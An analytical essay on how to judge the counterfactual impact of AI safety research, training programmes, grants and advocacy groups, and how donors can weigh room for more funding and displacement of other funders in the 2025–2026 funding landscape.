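A charity can give bed nets to some villages first and compare child deaths there with those in similar villages that are still waiting. The waiting villages give a good idea of what would have happened in the first villages without nets. A project that aims to prevent a global catastrophe has no such comparison group, because the catastrophe would affect the whole world.

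The catastrophe is also rare and may be many years away. Suppose the risk is 10% and a project lowers it by 0.01 percentage points, which would be a great achievement for a small team. An evaluator who could rerun history would need about 140 million runs with the project and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In reality there is only one run, and it will probably end without a catastrophe whether or not the project helped.

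Several parties usually share the credit for a result. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, said that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist" without MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams for a few weeks, says that two of Apollo's founders took part in its programme. Both programmes may have been essential, and so may Apollo's funders. Shapley values could divide the credit, but calculating them would require estimating what every combination of these parties would have achieved.

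A few projects may also produce most of the value. If 1 project in 100 does nearly all the good, an evaluator who studies 20 at random has an 82% chance of missing every important one and concluding that the programme achieved almost nothing. If the sample happens to include one, the evaluator will overestimate the programme's value about fivefold.

Very small effects are hard to tell from zero or from slight harm. If a project's true value is +0.1 and the errors in evaluating it have a standard deviation of 1, the evaluation will come out negative 46% of the time. Better measurement doesn't always solve this, because people can agree about what a project did and still disagree about whether it was good, as they do about RLHF.

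### How far to trust a high score

Suppose an evaluator scores a large number of projects. Their true impact has a standard deviation of 1, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3, and both follow a bell curve. To get the best guess of a project's true impact, the evaluator should multiply its score, measured from the average, by

variance of true impact ÷ (variance of true impact + variance of error) = 1² ÷ (1² + 3²) = 0.1

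A project that scores 10 above average is therefore probably only about 1 above average, and has a 15% chance of being below average. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. The correction is this large because a true impact of 10 would be ten standard deviations from the average, which practically never happens on a bell curve, while an error of 9 or more happens about once in 740 evaluations.

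Averaging nine independent evaluations would cut the standard deviation of the error to 1 and raise the best guess from 1 to 5. But evaluators who read the same summary, or who share a theory of how AI will go wrong, tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

The correction changes a lot if a few projects hold most of the value. Suppose 99% of projects achieve nothing and 1% have an impact of 10. The standard deviation of true impact is still about 1, and the measurement error is the same as before:

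| Score above average | Best guess above average, bell curve | Best guess above average, 1 project in 100 matters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 9.9 |

With heavy tails like these, a fairly good score means almost nothing, because it is far more likely to come from a poor project that scored too high than from a rare success that scored too low. A score of 10 is much more promising, since the project then has a 74% chance of being one of the rare successes. An evaluator who applied the bell-curve correction would lose most of that information.

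Evaluators' errors can have heavy tails too. If an evaluator misunderstands 1% of the useless projects so badly that they score like successes, the chance that a project scoring 10 is a real success falls from 74% to 43%. If a second evaluator, whose errors are independent of the first's, also gives the project a 10, the chance rises to 98%. Evaluators therefore gain much more from rechecking the few highest scores than from debating the order of those in the middle.

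Nobody knows the size of the error for safety research, but ratings of researchers give some idea. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* notes that reviewers for Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI are expected to spend only about ten minutes on each first-round application. It also quotes Beth Barnes, who was nearly fired twice and later ran a well-regarded project on evaluating models. In another case, a senior researcher rated 60 junior safety researchers and later revisited the ratings. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and one of the two people who turned out strongest had first been rated "below average".

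MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got a place but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. Some of this is expected, because mentors rate only the people who got in, who differ less than the applicants do. The ratings may not be very good either. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but the four scores mostly rose and fell together, as they would if each mentor had formed one general impression of each fellow.

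### Citations, acceptances and adoption

Papers are the easiest output to count. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists 33 fellows from one 2024 cohort. Of these, 31 had published, with an average of 37.8 citations each. Of the 87 fellows in a more recent cohort, 12 had published, with an average of 2.2. The later fellows had only had about six months to publish, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean they are worse. A funder who waits long enough to make a fair comparison may have to decide whether to fund several more cohorts in the meantime.

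Citations are also a biased measure of counterfactual impact, because a funder who rewards them may favour the results that someone else was most likely to produce anyway. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes research by Hill and Stein on protein structures. Papers on structures that several teams had worked out independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for those that only one team had worked out, probably because important proteins attract more teams and more readers.

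Acceptance by a conference shows that reviewers thought a paper was new and sound, but they don't assess whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. The team that classified the conference papers found that language models judge this poorly. People's judgements can also contradict each other.

Adoption by AI companies is closer to what funders want, since a safeguard only protects people once someone uses it. One way to apply this measure is to ask which safety techniques the companies would use if a sudden jump in computing power made their models dangerous tomorrow. A researcher who tried this some years ago named RLHF with the best available human evaluations, and training on inputs designed to make a model fail. The researcher also saw a modest chance that interpretability would expose a serious problem in time.

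A list of the techniques AI companies have adopted leaves out a lot of research impact. Early writing about deceptive models might help an engineer notice a warning sign and stop a training run, but no company would record this as adoption. Most new techniques do good by leading to better ones, so companies end up using a successor with a different name. Companies also adopt techniques because they are profitable. Every major developer took up RLHF or something like it, which shows that it was useful to them, but not whether it made the world safer.

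### Asking people what they would have done

Training programmes try to measure counterfactual impact by asking participants. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

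The 78% is much less impressive than it looks. "Possibly" could mean a chance of 10%. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the figure presumably covers just those who had. In that case, about 53% of respondents, or 24% of all alumni, told MATS that the programme might have been essential to a publication. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

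MATS now recommends treating a later survey of its alumni as an upper bound, because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply. That seems right for the share of alumni who owe their careers to the programme, but it may not hold for the programme's total value, since one organisation like Apollo could outweigh everything else in the survey.

Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) combined a survey with participants' publication records. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and Arb's directors are themselves alumni, though the main investigator worked independently. Arb wanted to know what share of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so, and got four very different answers:

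| Method | People converted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First AI or AI safety publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, assuming it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Arb settled on a conversion rate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. A camp for about 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, so Arb's middle estimates came to $12,000–30,000 per new researcher. The estimate falls to about $2,900 with the cheapest camp and the highest conversion rate, and rises to about $190,000 with the most expensive camp and the lowest rate. The higher figure is more than the $80,000 a year that Arb thought it cost to fund an existing researcher.

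Even the publication records don't show what would have happened without the camp. Someone who signs up is already interested in AI safety and might have published a first paper that year anyway. Arb also couldn't judge how good the new researchers' work was. In a reply to a reader, one of the report's authors converted the results into 333 years of research per million dollars. When a reader objected that this was too optimistic, the author discounted later years by 20% a year, counted only half of the recruits as scientists, and got about 75.

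A comparison group would help measure a training programme's impact more than a better questionnaire would. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had compared participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Most of these programmes score their applicants and reject a large majority, so Thomas-Walters suggests comparing people who just got in with people who just missed, and looking up which of them work full time on AI safety eighteen months later. The programmes could do this with past applicants, without changing whom they admit.

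Studies of training programmes may have too few participants to detect small effects. If a programme improves careers by 0.05 standard deviations, a study would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For an effect of 0.3, it would need about 175 per group, which is still more than one MATS cohort. A funder could easily close a programme that works because a small study found no effect. Thomas-Walters therefore wants several programmes to pool their data, though the pooled result would not show which of them is best.

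A member of the training programme ML4Good replied that the best three participants in a group of 15 often seem to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The programme could have a large effect on both top and borderline participants. Suppose a top participant does work worth 100 a year and the programme gets them started three months sooner, which adds 25. A borderline participant who would otherwise never have joined the field does work worth 5 a year for five years, which also adds 25. A study comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff would measure only the second gain.

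Ryan Kidd of MATS doubted that slow studies are worth doing when advanced AI may be only a few years away, and said that the most important results, such as new organisations, often take 6–18 months to appear. This is a fair objection to choosing fellows by lottery, because mentors are volunteers who want to pick the people they work with, but a weak one to looking up what past applicants did. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail, but it hasn't published the investigations, so outsiders can't tell how it dealt with these problems.

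### Asking experts to compare grants

Another approach is to ask well-informed people to compare grants. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers who knew the field to estimate the relative counterfactual value of nine grants, four years after Open Philanthropy made them. Most spent two or three hours on the task.

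Each researcher first used an app to compare grants in pairs, judging which was more valuable and by how much. They then sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with a reference grant in its group, and compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. For both methods, they gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true value.

Five of the researchers completed both methods for all nine grants, which makes 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 of these pairs, or 42%, the researcher's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. When two ranges don't overlap, at least one must be wrong. If the researchers had been right 90% of the time with each method, this could have happened in at most 20% of pairs, so they were overconfident.

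Later the group met for an hour to discuss the grants and then gave new estimates, which Sempere describes as mostly in agreement. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, four of the six ranges lay between 20 and 233. Another ran from 0.1 to 1,000, and the last from −16 to 54. All six ranges include 48 to 54. But a range from 0.1 to 1,000 is wide enough to overlap with almost any estimate, and one that starts below zero includes the possibility that the grant did harm. The researchers may also have converged because they learned from each other, deferred to whoever sounded most confident, or had all read the same briefing. Sempere counts the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy and suggests asking a separate group to repeat the exercise.

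Most of the researchers thought a few grants held most of the value. Before the discussion, one attributed 71% of the total value of all nine grants to the Oxford grant. In the raw comparisons Sempere published, another researcher valued a class of doctoral fellowships at about 657 times as much as a machine-learning security grant to Stanford. The fellowships had cost about 11 times as much, so their estimated value per dollar was still nearly 60 times as high.

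Sempere also tried to estimate the value of the Oxford group step by step. Sempere assumed a 12% chance that somebody builds AI as capable as people before 2030, a 30% chance that, if this happens, it happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that, if it happens in Britain, DeepMind does it. Sempere then assumed that the group's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three probabilities by this five-point increase gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.16 percentage points, although Sempere's post reports half that.

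The advantage of this method is that a critic can see which step to question, in this case the last. Sempere based the five-point improvement mostly on the group's leader having taken a senior post at DeepMind, and thought the true figure might be below half a point. Using half a point would by itself make the answer ten times smaller.

Vague questions add to the disagreement. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked people to compare grants with outcomes such as a 5% improvement in policy. One reader replied that, on the most natural reading, 32.5 good explanatory videos would improve the American government's competence on AI risk by more than 5%, because that competence was close to zero. The reader added that any clarification of the question would change the answer wildly.

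### How often somebody else makes the same discovery

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a particular result, but they can find out how often two people produce the same one. Clancy reviews several attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the results of their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein found that independent teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases.

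If a project takes a year and the chance that someone else publishes the result first stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else would publish it within 20 years. An example from the Cold War provides some support for this estimate. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years asking everyone in the United States who might know how to solve a certain problem, and then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

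Important discoveries seem to be different. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105, more than one person or team had made a serious attempt or described a design that might have worked. For 72, more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded. Potter relied on a list of famous inventions and often had to guess whether the inventors knew of each other's work. Thomas Hancock, for example, examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's hardened rubber before developing his own process for hardening it.

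Even these counts could be too low, because people usually stop working on a problem when somebody else solves it. Brooke describes the sociologist Robert Merton's view that discoveries with a single discoverer are mostly ones where others stopped because somebody else got there first. Clancy accepts that important ideas attract many more people. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year instead of 2–3%, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery within 20 years falls to 12%.

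Five years may be a more useful period for AI safety. At 2.5% a year, there is an 88% chance that nobody else would find a result within five years, and at 10% a year the chance is still 59%. At either rate, most safety results would not have appeared in that period without the people who produced them. But these rates come from slower fields. A popular topic such as interpretability could easily have a rate of 50% a year, which would leave a 3% chance that nobody else would find the result.

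The history also suggests where to look for work that nobody else would do. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. John Wentworth looked for such cases in his 2024 search for highly counterfactual discoveries, which produced the examples of penicillin and Pasteur. Participants suggested candidates from memory and didn't count the discoveries that failed the test, so the search can't show how common such cases are. It also offers little help in choosing work in advance, because ideas that nobody else thinks are important are usually unimportant.

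### If most of the work is useless

Some people who worry about AI risk think that most current alignment research is useless. One of them adds that most work in any field is useless, so it would be surprising if alignment were different. The small number of highly valued grants in Sempere's experiment fits this view, though six people's guesses can't establish it.

Even if most projects fail, the field could be an excellent place to give. Suppose 99 projects in 100 achieve nothing, each project costs $100,000, and a donor values the one success at $50 million. The average project is then worth $500,000, five times what it costs. At an event recorded by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky compared this kind of giving to venture capital, where an investor can accept that most bets will fail. The argument works only if nobody can pick out the useless projects beforehand. If experts could reliably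 identify half of them, funding that half would be a waste. A donor who talks about long shots should also be able to describe what success would look like.

Some apparently useless work also has value. Suppose five teams would each spend a year on an approach that fails. If the first team publishes its failure before the others start, it saves the other four a year each. If nobody else was going to try the approach, publishing the failure saves no time. Null results are therefore worth most on popular topics, where someone else is most likely to have found a new positive result anyway. They can also do harm, because a team that tested a good idea badly may persuade others to drop it.

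A replication is most valuable when the original result was surprising and many people plan to build on it. In the earlier example, a second independent evaluation raised the chance that an apparent success was real from 43% to 98%. Replicating a result that nobody uses achieves very little, even if done carefully.

Training is the hardest of these benefits to assess. A student may learn from a pointless project how to do a good one. AI Safety Camp's short projects, for example, probably mattered less than what some of the participants did later at Redwood Research and Apollo. But a student could also learn by working on something useful, so the training justifies a pointless project only if no better one was available. Some trainees leave AI safety. One of the 72 MATS alumni in the 2024 survey was working on AI capabilities, as were two others who replied later.

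### When an evaluation finds nothing

Finding no impact is good evidence of failure only when a success would probably have been visible. Suppose 20% of groups of a certain kind succeed, and an evaluator finds no sign of success in one of them. If the evaluator would have detected a success 90% of the time, the chance that this group succeeded falls to about 2%. If the evaluator would have detected one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%.

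A team that set out in 2022 to get AI companies to use its monitoring software should by now be able to name one that does. If it can't, it has probably failed, even if it claims long-term influence. A team that has spent the same four years on ways to verify a treaty may have nothing to show because no government has yet agreed to one. In that case, the lack of results isn't evidence for or against the team. A donor has to judge the plan itself by asking whether the method would work if governments wanted it. An engineer who knows data centres could begin to check that now.

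## Judging an organisation before giving it money or joining it

A group can have a good plan and still have no use for another donation, because it already has enough money or because a large funder is about to fund it. Before supporting it, a donor or recruit needs to ask what the next dollar or hire would do, who else would provide the money or take the job, and who else would do the work if the group didn't. The last answer depends mostly on AI companies and similar nonprofits, whose plans are hard to predict. A few emails can often largely answer the other questions.

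### Room for more funding

An organisation's room for more funding is how much more money it can use before the value of a further dollar drops sharply. Suppose a research group could use another $300,000 next year to keep two good researchers whose grants are ending, and $400,000 on top of that to buy the computing time they need. Beyond that, it could only spend more by hiring people whom nobody on its staff has time to manage. Its room for more funding is $700,000, so most of a $2 million gift would go unspent.

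Excellent past results don't show at what point this drop occurs. A donor can ask the group for its budget at two or three levels of income and the planned start date of each new hire. If a post has stayed empty for months even though the group had the money for it, the group needs a new hire more than a donation.

The answer can change within a few years. Zvi (2025), who recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that worthy applicants were hard to find in 2021. In 2024 there were plenty, and by 2025 many good ones were outgrowing what the Fund could support.

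### When a gift frees another funder's money

Suppose a large funder has promised to cover any part of the group's $2 million budget that the group can't raise elsewhere. A donor then gives the group $200,000. The group will thank the donor in its annual report, but it still spends $2 million and does the work it would have done anyway. The large funder now pays $200,000 less and has that money for its next-best grant. If a dollar does 5 units of good at the group and 2 units in that next-best grant, the donor has added 2 units per dollar.

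More generally, let d be the share of a gift that another funder would otherwise have provided. The gift's value per dollar is

(1 − d) × value at the group + d × value of the other funder's next-best grant

If d is 50%, the gift in the example is worth 3.5 units per dollar. The large funder's next-best grant matters as much as the group does, but few donors ask about it.

A donation can also attract other funding. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute up to $1.3 million and to Palisade Research up to $900,000. If each dollar donated brings in a matching dollar that would otherwise have gone to a next-best grant, the total using the values above is 5 + (5 − 2) = 8 units per dollar donated. If the fund would have given the group the matching money anyway, the total is 5.

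For technical research on a standard topic, d is probably high. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned about $40 million of grants over five months in 2025 and offered to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. A British government programme has over £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced 60 projects in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A researcher with a strong proposal can apply to both, so a private donor who funds the proposal may only be saving one of them money.

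Donors sometimes wait for others to pay first. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, explains the incentive with two funders who both like project A best but disagree about second place. If the first funder waits and the second pays for A, the first can fund its own second choice. But if both wait, A gets no money. Funders can also mistake each other's hesitation for a judgement about the project. Sempere adds that the Long-Term Future Fund tends to spend about an hour on each grant, so its refusal may be weak evidence about an applicant.

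### Who has money in 2026

Coefficient Giving still provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that its share falls from about 73% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz gave more than $600 million to all causes in fiscal 2025 and still had about $21 billion.

Much larger sums may follow. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, though many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. The company's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't decided when or to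 whom they will give, as World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* puts the value of that stake at about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in late 2025. If the foundation gives $250 million to AI safety in 2026, as the bulletin projects, that will be less than 0.2% of the stake's value. The foundation's grants are therefore a better guide than its wealth to whether safety groups still need money.

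Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That figure covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, so AI safety will get only part of it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that after the listings, money for independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on those companies' share prices.

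Funders also need grantmakers to decide where the money goes. The Counterfactual, a newsletter by Sophie Kim, estimates that the field has 30 to 60 of them. Three investigators at Coefficient handled $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025, or about $47 million each. At that rate, 30 to 60 grantmakers could give away $1.4–2.8 billion a year, which is about what funders expect to give in 2026. Giving away $10 billion a year would take more than 200 grantmakers.

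Coefficient roughly tripled its technical team and its grants within a year, and one of its grantmakers thought the average grant did about as much good as before. This suggests that it had been missing good projects. Peter Favaloro, another grantmaker there, had earlier agreed that the team was too small, but said it had searched for missed opportunities and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Both grantmakers could be right if good projects need help to get started. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes grantmakers who devise a proposal themselves and then look for someone to carry it out.

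The shortage makes grantmaking an attractive job for someone who is good at it. If a grantmaker is responsible for $47 million a year and their grants do 2% more good than those of the runner-up for the job would have, they add the equivalent of about $930,000 a year. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, mentions that BlueDot is developing a course to train more grantmakers.

The shortage also affects what private donors should look for. If Coefficient has money but too little staff time, a gift to one of its regular grantees may replace money Coefficient would have given, which then goes unspent. A donor who investigates and funds a small group that no grantmaker has had time to look at displaces much less funding from others.

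### Giving before the money arrives

In late 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, reasoned that if a lot of money will reach a cause next year, a donation does more good this year. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that his point started a discussion among effective altruists. Suppose spending on AI safety rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $5.4 billion in 2028. Under the logarithmic model, a dollar spent in 2028 does a third as much good as one spent in 2026, so a donor who invests the money and waits would have to triple it in two years to do the same amount of good.

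This applies only to money a group spends before the new donors arrive. If the group saves the gift for its 2028 budget, the gift will probably replace money it could easily have raised by then.

Early gifts can do the most good when they create something for later donors to support. Suppose $200,000 pays for a new group's first year and gives it a 30% chance of attracting $5 million from a large funder. If each dollar from that funder does 3 units of good at the group, compared with 2 in the funder's next-best grant, the expected gain is 0.3 × 5,000,000 × (3 − 2) = 1.5 million units. That is 7.5 units for each dollar of the original gift, before counting the first year's work. But if the group does no more good per dollar than the funder's next-best grant, this gain disappears, however much money the group raises.

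Expected money can also fail to arrive. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with its Future Fund. Some people had already left jobs to start safety groups, so more applicants then competed for about as much money as there had been before the Fund existed. Transformer notes that Anthropic has real products and revenue, and Kaufman doesn't expect gifts of legitimately earned shares to be clawed back the way FTX grants were. A fall in share prices could still shrink future gifts.

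Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted quoted Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that older funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to such a fall. Tuna and Moskovitz's Anthropic stake was worth only about $500 million in November 2025, compared with their other $21 billion, but a crash in AI would probably hurt other technology shares as well. A group that hires because of one donor's pledge should know which salaries it would stop paying if the pledge shrank by 80%.

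Some groups can't accept the new money. METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Donors with no such ties are therefore harder to replace at METR than at Epoch AI, a research group that accepts money from AI companies. Transformer expects groups that campaign to stop AI development, such as PauseAI, to receive little from Anthropic's shareholders.

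### Lobbying groups and research charities

In 2026 some effective altruists argued that donors should switch from research charities to lobbying groups. Under American tax law, donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A "social welfare" organisation, or 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit, but donors can't deduct gifts to it.

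Supporters of the switch point to how much research charities already receive. In 2025 Coefficient gave nearly $40 million to MATS, about $37 million to Redwood Research and about $26 million to BlueDot Impact. That year, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, spent $310,000 on lobbying. The Counterfactual contrasts that sum with the $105 million the AI industry spent on federal lobbying, and with Leading the Future, a $125 million campaign fund that OpenAI's president helped finance.

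The companies clearly have far more to spend, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Eleven large technology companies together spent the $105 million, some of it on lobbying about issues other than AI, whereas a single safety group spent the $310,000. Anthropic has given $20 million to another group, Public First Action, which supports AI safety legislation.

Lobbying groups do well on the question of who else would pay, because many of the usual funders can't easily close the gap. Private foundations face legal restrictions on paying for lobbying, and Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving for the 5% of its shares set aside for public benefit. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* makes a similar point about partisan groups and candidates, who can't take some kinds of institutional money and need small donors. American law also caps what one person can give a candidate, so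 a billionaire can't simply replace a thousand small gifts with one large one.

Gifts to lobbying groups aren't tax-deductible, which counts against them. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. The first 0.5% of income, or $25,000, isn't deductible. The donor deducts the other $975,000 at a rate of 35%, which saves $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. The donor could instead give that $658,750 to a lobbying group, but this would do more good only if each dollar did more than about 1.52 times as much good there as at the charity. If an employer also doubled gifts to charities but not to lobbying groups, each dollar would have to do about three times as much. A donor with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 can't deduct any of it, so the two options cost the same. These figures don't apply to gifts of shares, which follow different tax rules.

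The case for switching cited only three policy grants among Coefficient's 158 in 2025, a count based on searching for the word "policy". In a reply, a reader quickly named five more above $1 million, including grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. As far as the original count's author knew, the recipients were all charities, so the correction weakens the claim that funders ignore policy more than the claim that they avoid lobbying.

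In another reply, someone objected to sorting groups by tax status, because some charities also do advocacy. Palisade, which shows policymakers what AI systems can do, and PauseAI US, which organises protests, are both charities, and the person replying thought they were short of money too. Sorting groups by whether they do advocacy seems better. A donor who wants to support advocacy can often keep the tax deduction by giving to a charity that does it.

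Dickens used this division in a 2025 review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The review identified 77 organisations in the areas it covered. It includes a quick estimate that turning safety proposals into law and practice gets less than 10% as much money as research. It also cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Dickens recommends talking to policymakers about existential risk and drafting bills for them. The review lists seven groups that talk to policymakers about existential risk, some with at most one full-time person on it.

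Advocacy's low share of the money doesn't by itself show that it should get more. Suppose research receives ten times as much as advocacy and returns are logarithmic. If the ideal ratio of research to advocacy funding is five to one, a dollar does twice as much good in advocacy, which is enough to make up for a lost deduction. If the ideal ratio is eight to one, a dollar does only 1.25 times as much good there, so the donor should stay with a charity unless an advocacy group can take deductible gifts. Nobody knows the ideal ratio, but anyone who recommends switching to advocacy is assuming it is low enough to justify the switch.

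Dickens takes seriously the objection that advocacy can backfire. Talk of how powerful AI will become has encouraged people to build it, so Dickens wants advocates to stress the danger of losing control instead. In an earlier review of the evidence, Dickens found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, and infers that milder advocacy probably doesn't backfire either. Dickens admits that this is indirect evidence about lobbying. Dickens also cites a finding that is more useful to a donor, from a 2009 book on American lobbying. Most factors didn't predict which side won, but one of the best predictors was how many former policymakers a side employed, so a donor can ask a lobbying group how many it has.

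There is also a limit to how much money these groups can use. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a few are ready to spend large sums in Washington, and that giving them too much would provoke opponents. In 2026 two members of Congress drafted a bill that would have made strong state rules on frontier AI into federal law but overridden many other state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against one of the two members. Leicht liked the draft and worries that politicians will now be afraid to propose compromises. The group may have been right to oppose the bill, but a donor who wanted that compromise had almost no other group to fund.

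The Counterfactual maintains that research can't absorb billions of dollars but mass media and politics can. Being able to spend money is a weak test of room for more funding, though, because a campaign can always buy more advertisements, even after they have stopped changing anyone's mind. At present, the case for giving to advocacy is strongest when a competent group can name the people it would hire and the legislators they would meet.

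### How low a price to demand

Some donors want a fixed standard instead of a new comparison each time. Sempere wrote *Thresholds* years before publishing it, for SoGive, a group that advises donors. It estimates what a donor should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points:

| Threshold | Estimated cost per basis point | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | About $5.4 million (mean) | Fund anything cheaper with enthusiasm |
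| Technical safety research | About $27 million (median) | Fund anything cheaper, otherwise consider paying for research |
| Maximum | About $3.2 billion (median) | Reject anything more expensive |

Sempere calculates the ambitious threshold by dividing the money available for reducing existential risk, an estimated $3–15 billion, by a total risk of 7–30%. The research threshold combines guesses about how many people work on AI safety, what they cost and how much they have reduced the risk. For the maximum, Sempere imagines humanity paying 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to eliminate the risk.

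The ambitious threshold rises with the amount of money available. If donors had $50 billion for existential risk and the total risk were 18.5%, the threshold would be about $27 million per basis point, five times the original figure. Projects that were too expensive for donors a few years ago may now be worth funding.

A donor can't use these figures to choose between two similar research groups. To meet the research threshold, a group that costs $2 million a year would have to reduce existential risk by about 1 in 135,000 each year, and nobody can measure that. Sempere's range for research also spans a factor of about 700, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The thresholds are most useful for rejecting projects that would be too expensive even on generous assumptions.

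### Starting another organisation

In 2023 the founder of a new safety organisation argued that the field needed many more such organisations, because employers and training programmes were turning away good applicants and existing groups weren't growing fast enough to hire them. The founder guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places, depending on the standard used. A funder could give up to five people $100,000–300,000 each for a year of research. If the group failed, its members could look for jobs at other groups, so little would be lost.

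The founder acknowledged having an interest in the conclusion. One writer later warned people planning a programme to help start such groups that new organisations tend to drift towards work that isn't neglected, because founders usually have skills that are already in demand and funders want a clear plan within months. A team with six months of funding will avoid a strange idea that might take a year to show results. The writer recommended guaranteeing at least two years of support to teams meant to explore.

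There is much more money for founders now. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a call for new safety initiatives, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the call offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The 2023 proposal would have given a team of five at most $1.5 million. *Project Tailwind*, the call's page, asks founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", a direct attempt to prevent the drift. This may only partly succeed, since founders who read the same list of ideas may choose the same ones.

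The 2023 argument is therefore a weaker reason for private donors to fund new groups, because a good founder can now ask Coefficient for money first. It is still a good argument for people who could run such a group to do so. Training programmes expected about twice as many graduates in 2026 as safety organisations had staff in 2025, and the graduates who stay in the field will need managers. A private donor can still help a founder whose idea is too political for Coefficient or too unusual to explain in an application.

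### One organisation, step by step

Assay is an invented nonprofit with ten staff that checks whether safety research written by AI systems is sound. It has $2 million for next year and wants another $500,000, which a donor is considering giving in full. The donor's best alternative does 1 unit of good per dollar.

The donor first asks what the money would do. Assay would hire two engineers, who could start in March, and check 16 studies a year instead of 10. The donor values this at 2 units per dollar. Assay has nobody to manage a third engineer, so its room for more funding is $500,000.

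Next, the donor asks two AI companies and a government institute whether they plan similar checks. The donor guesses that 30% of the value would exist without Assay, after allowing for what these three organisations would otherwise do with their time. This reduces the estimate to 1.4 units per dollar.

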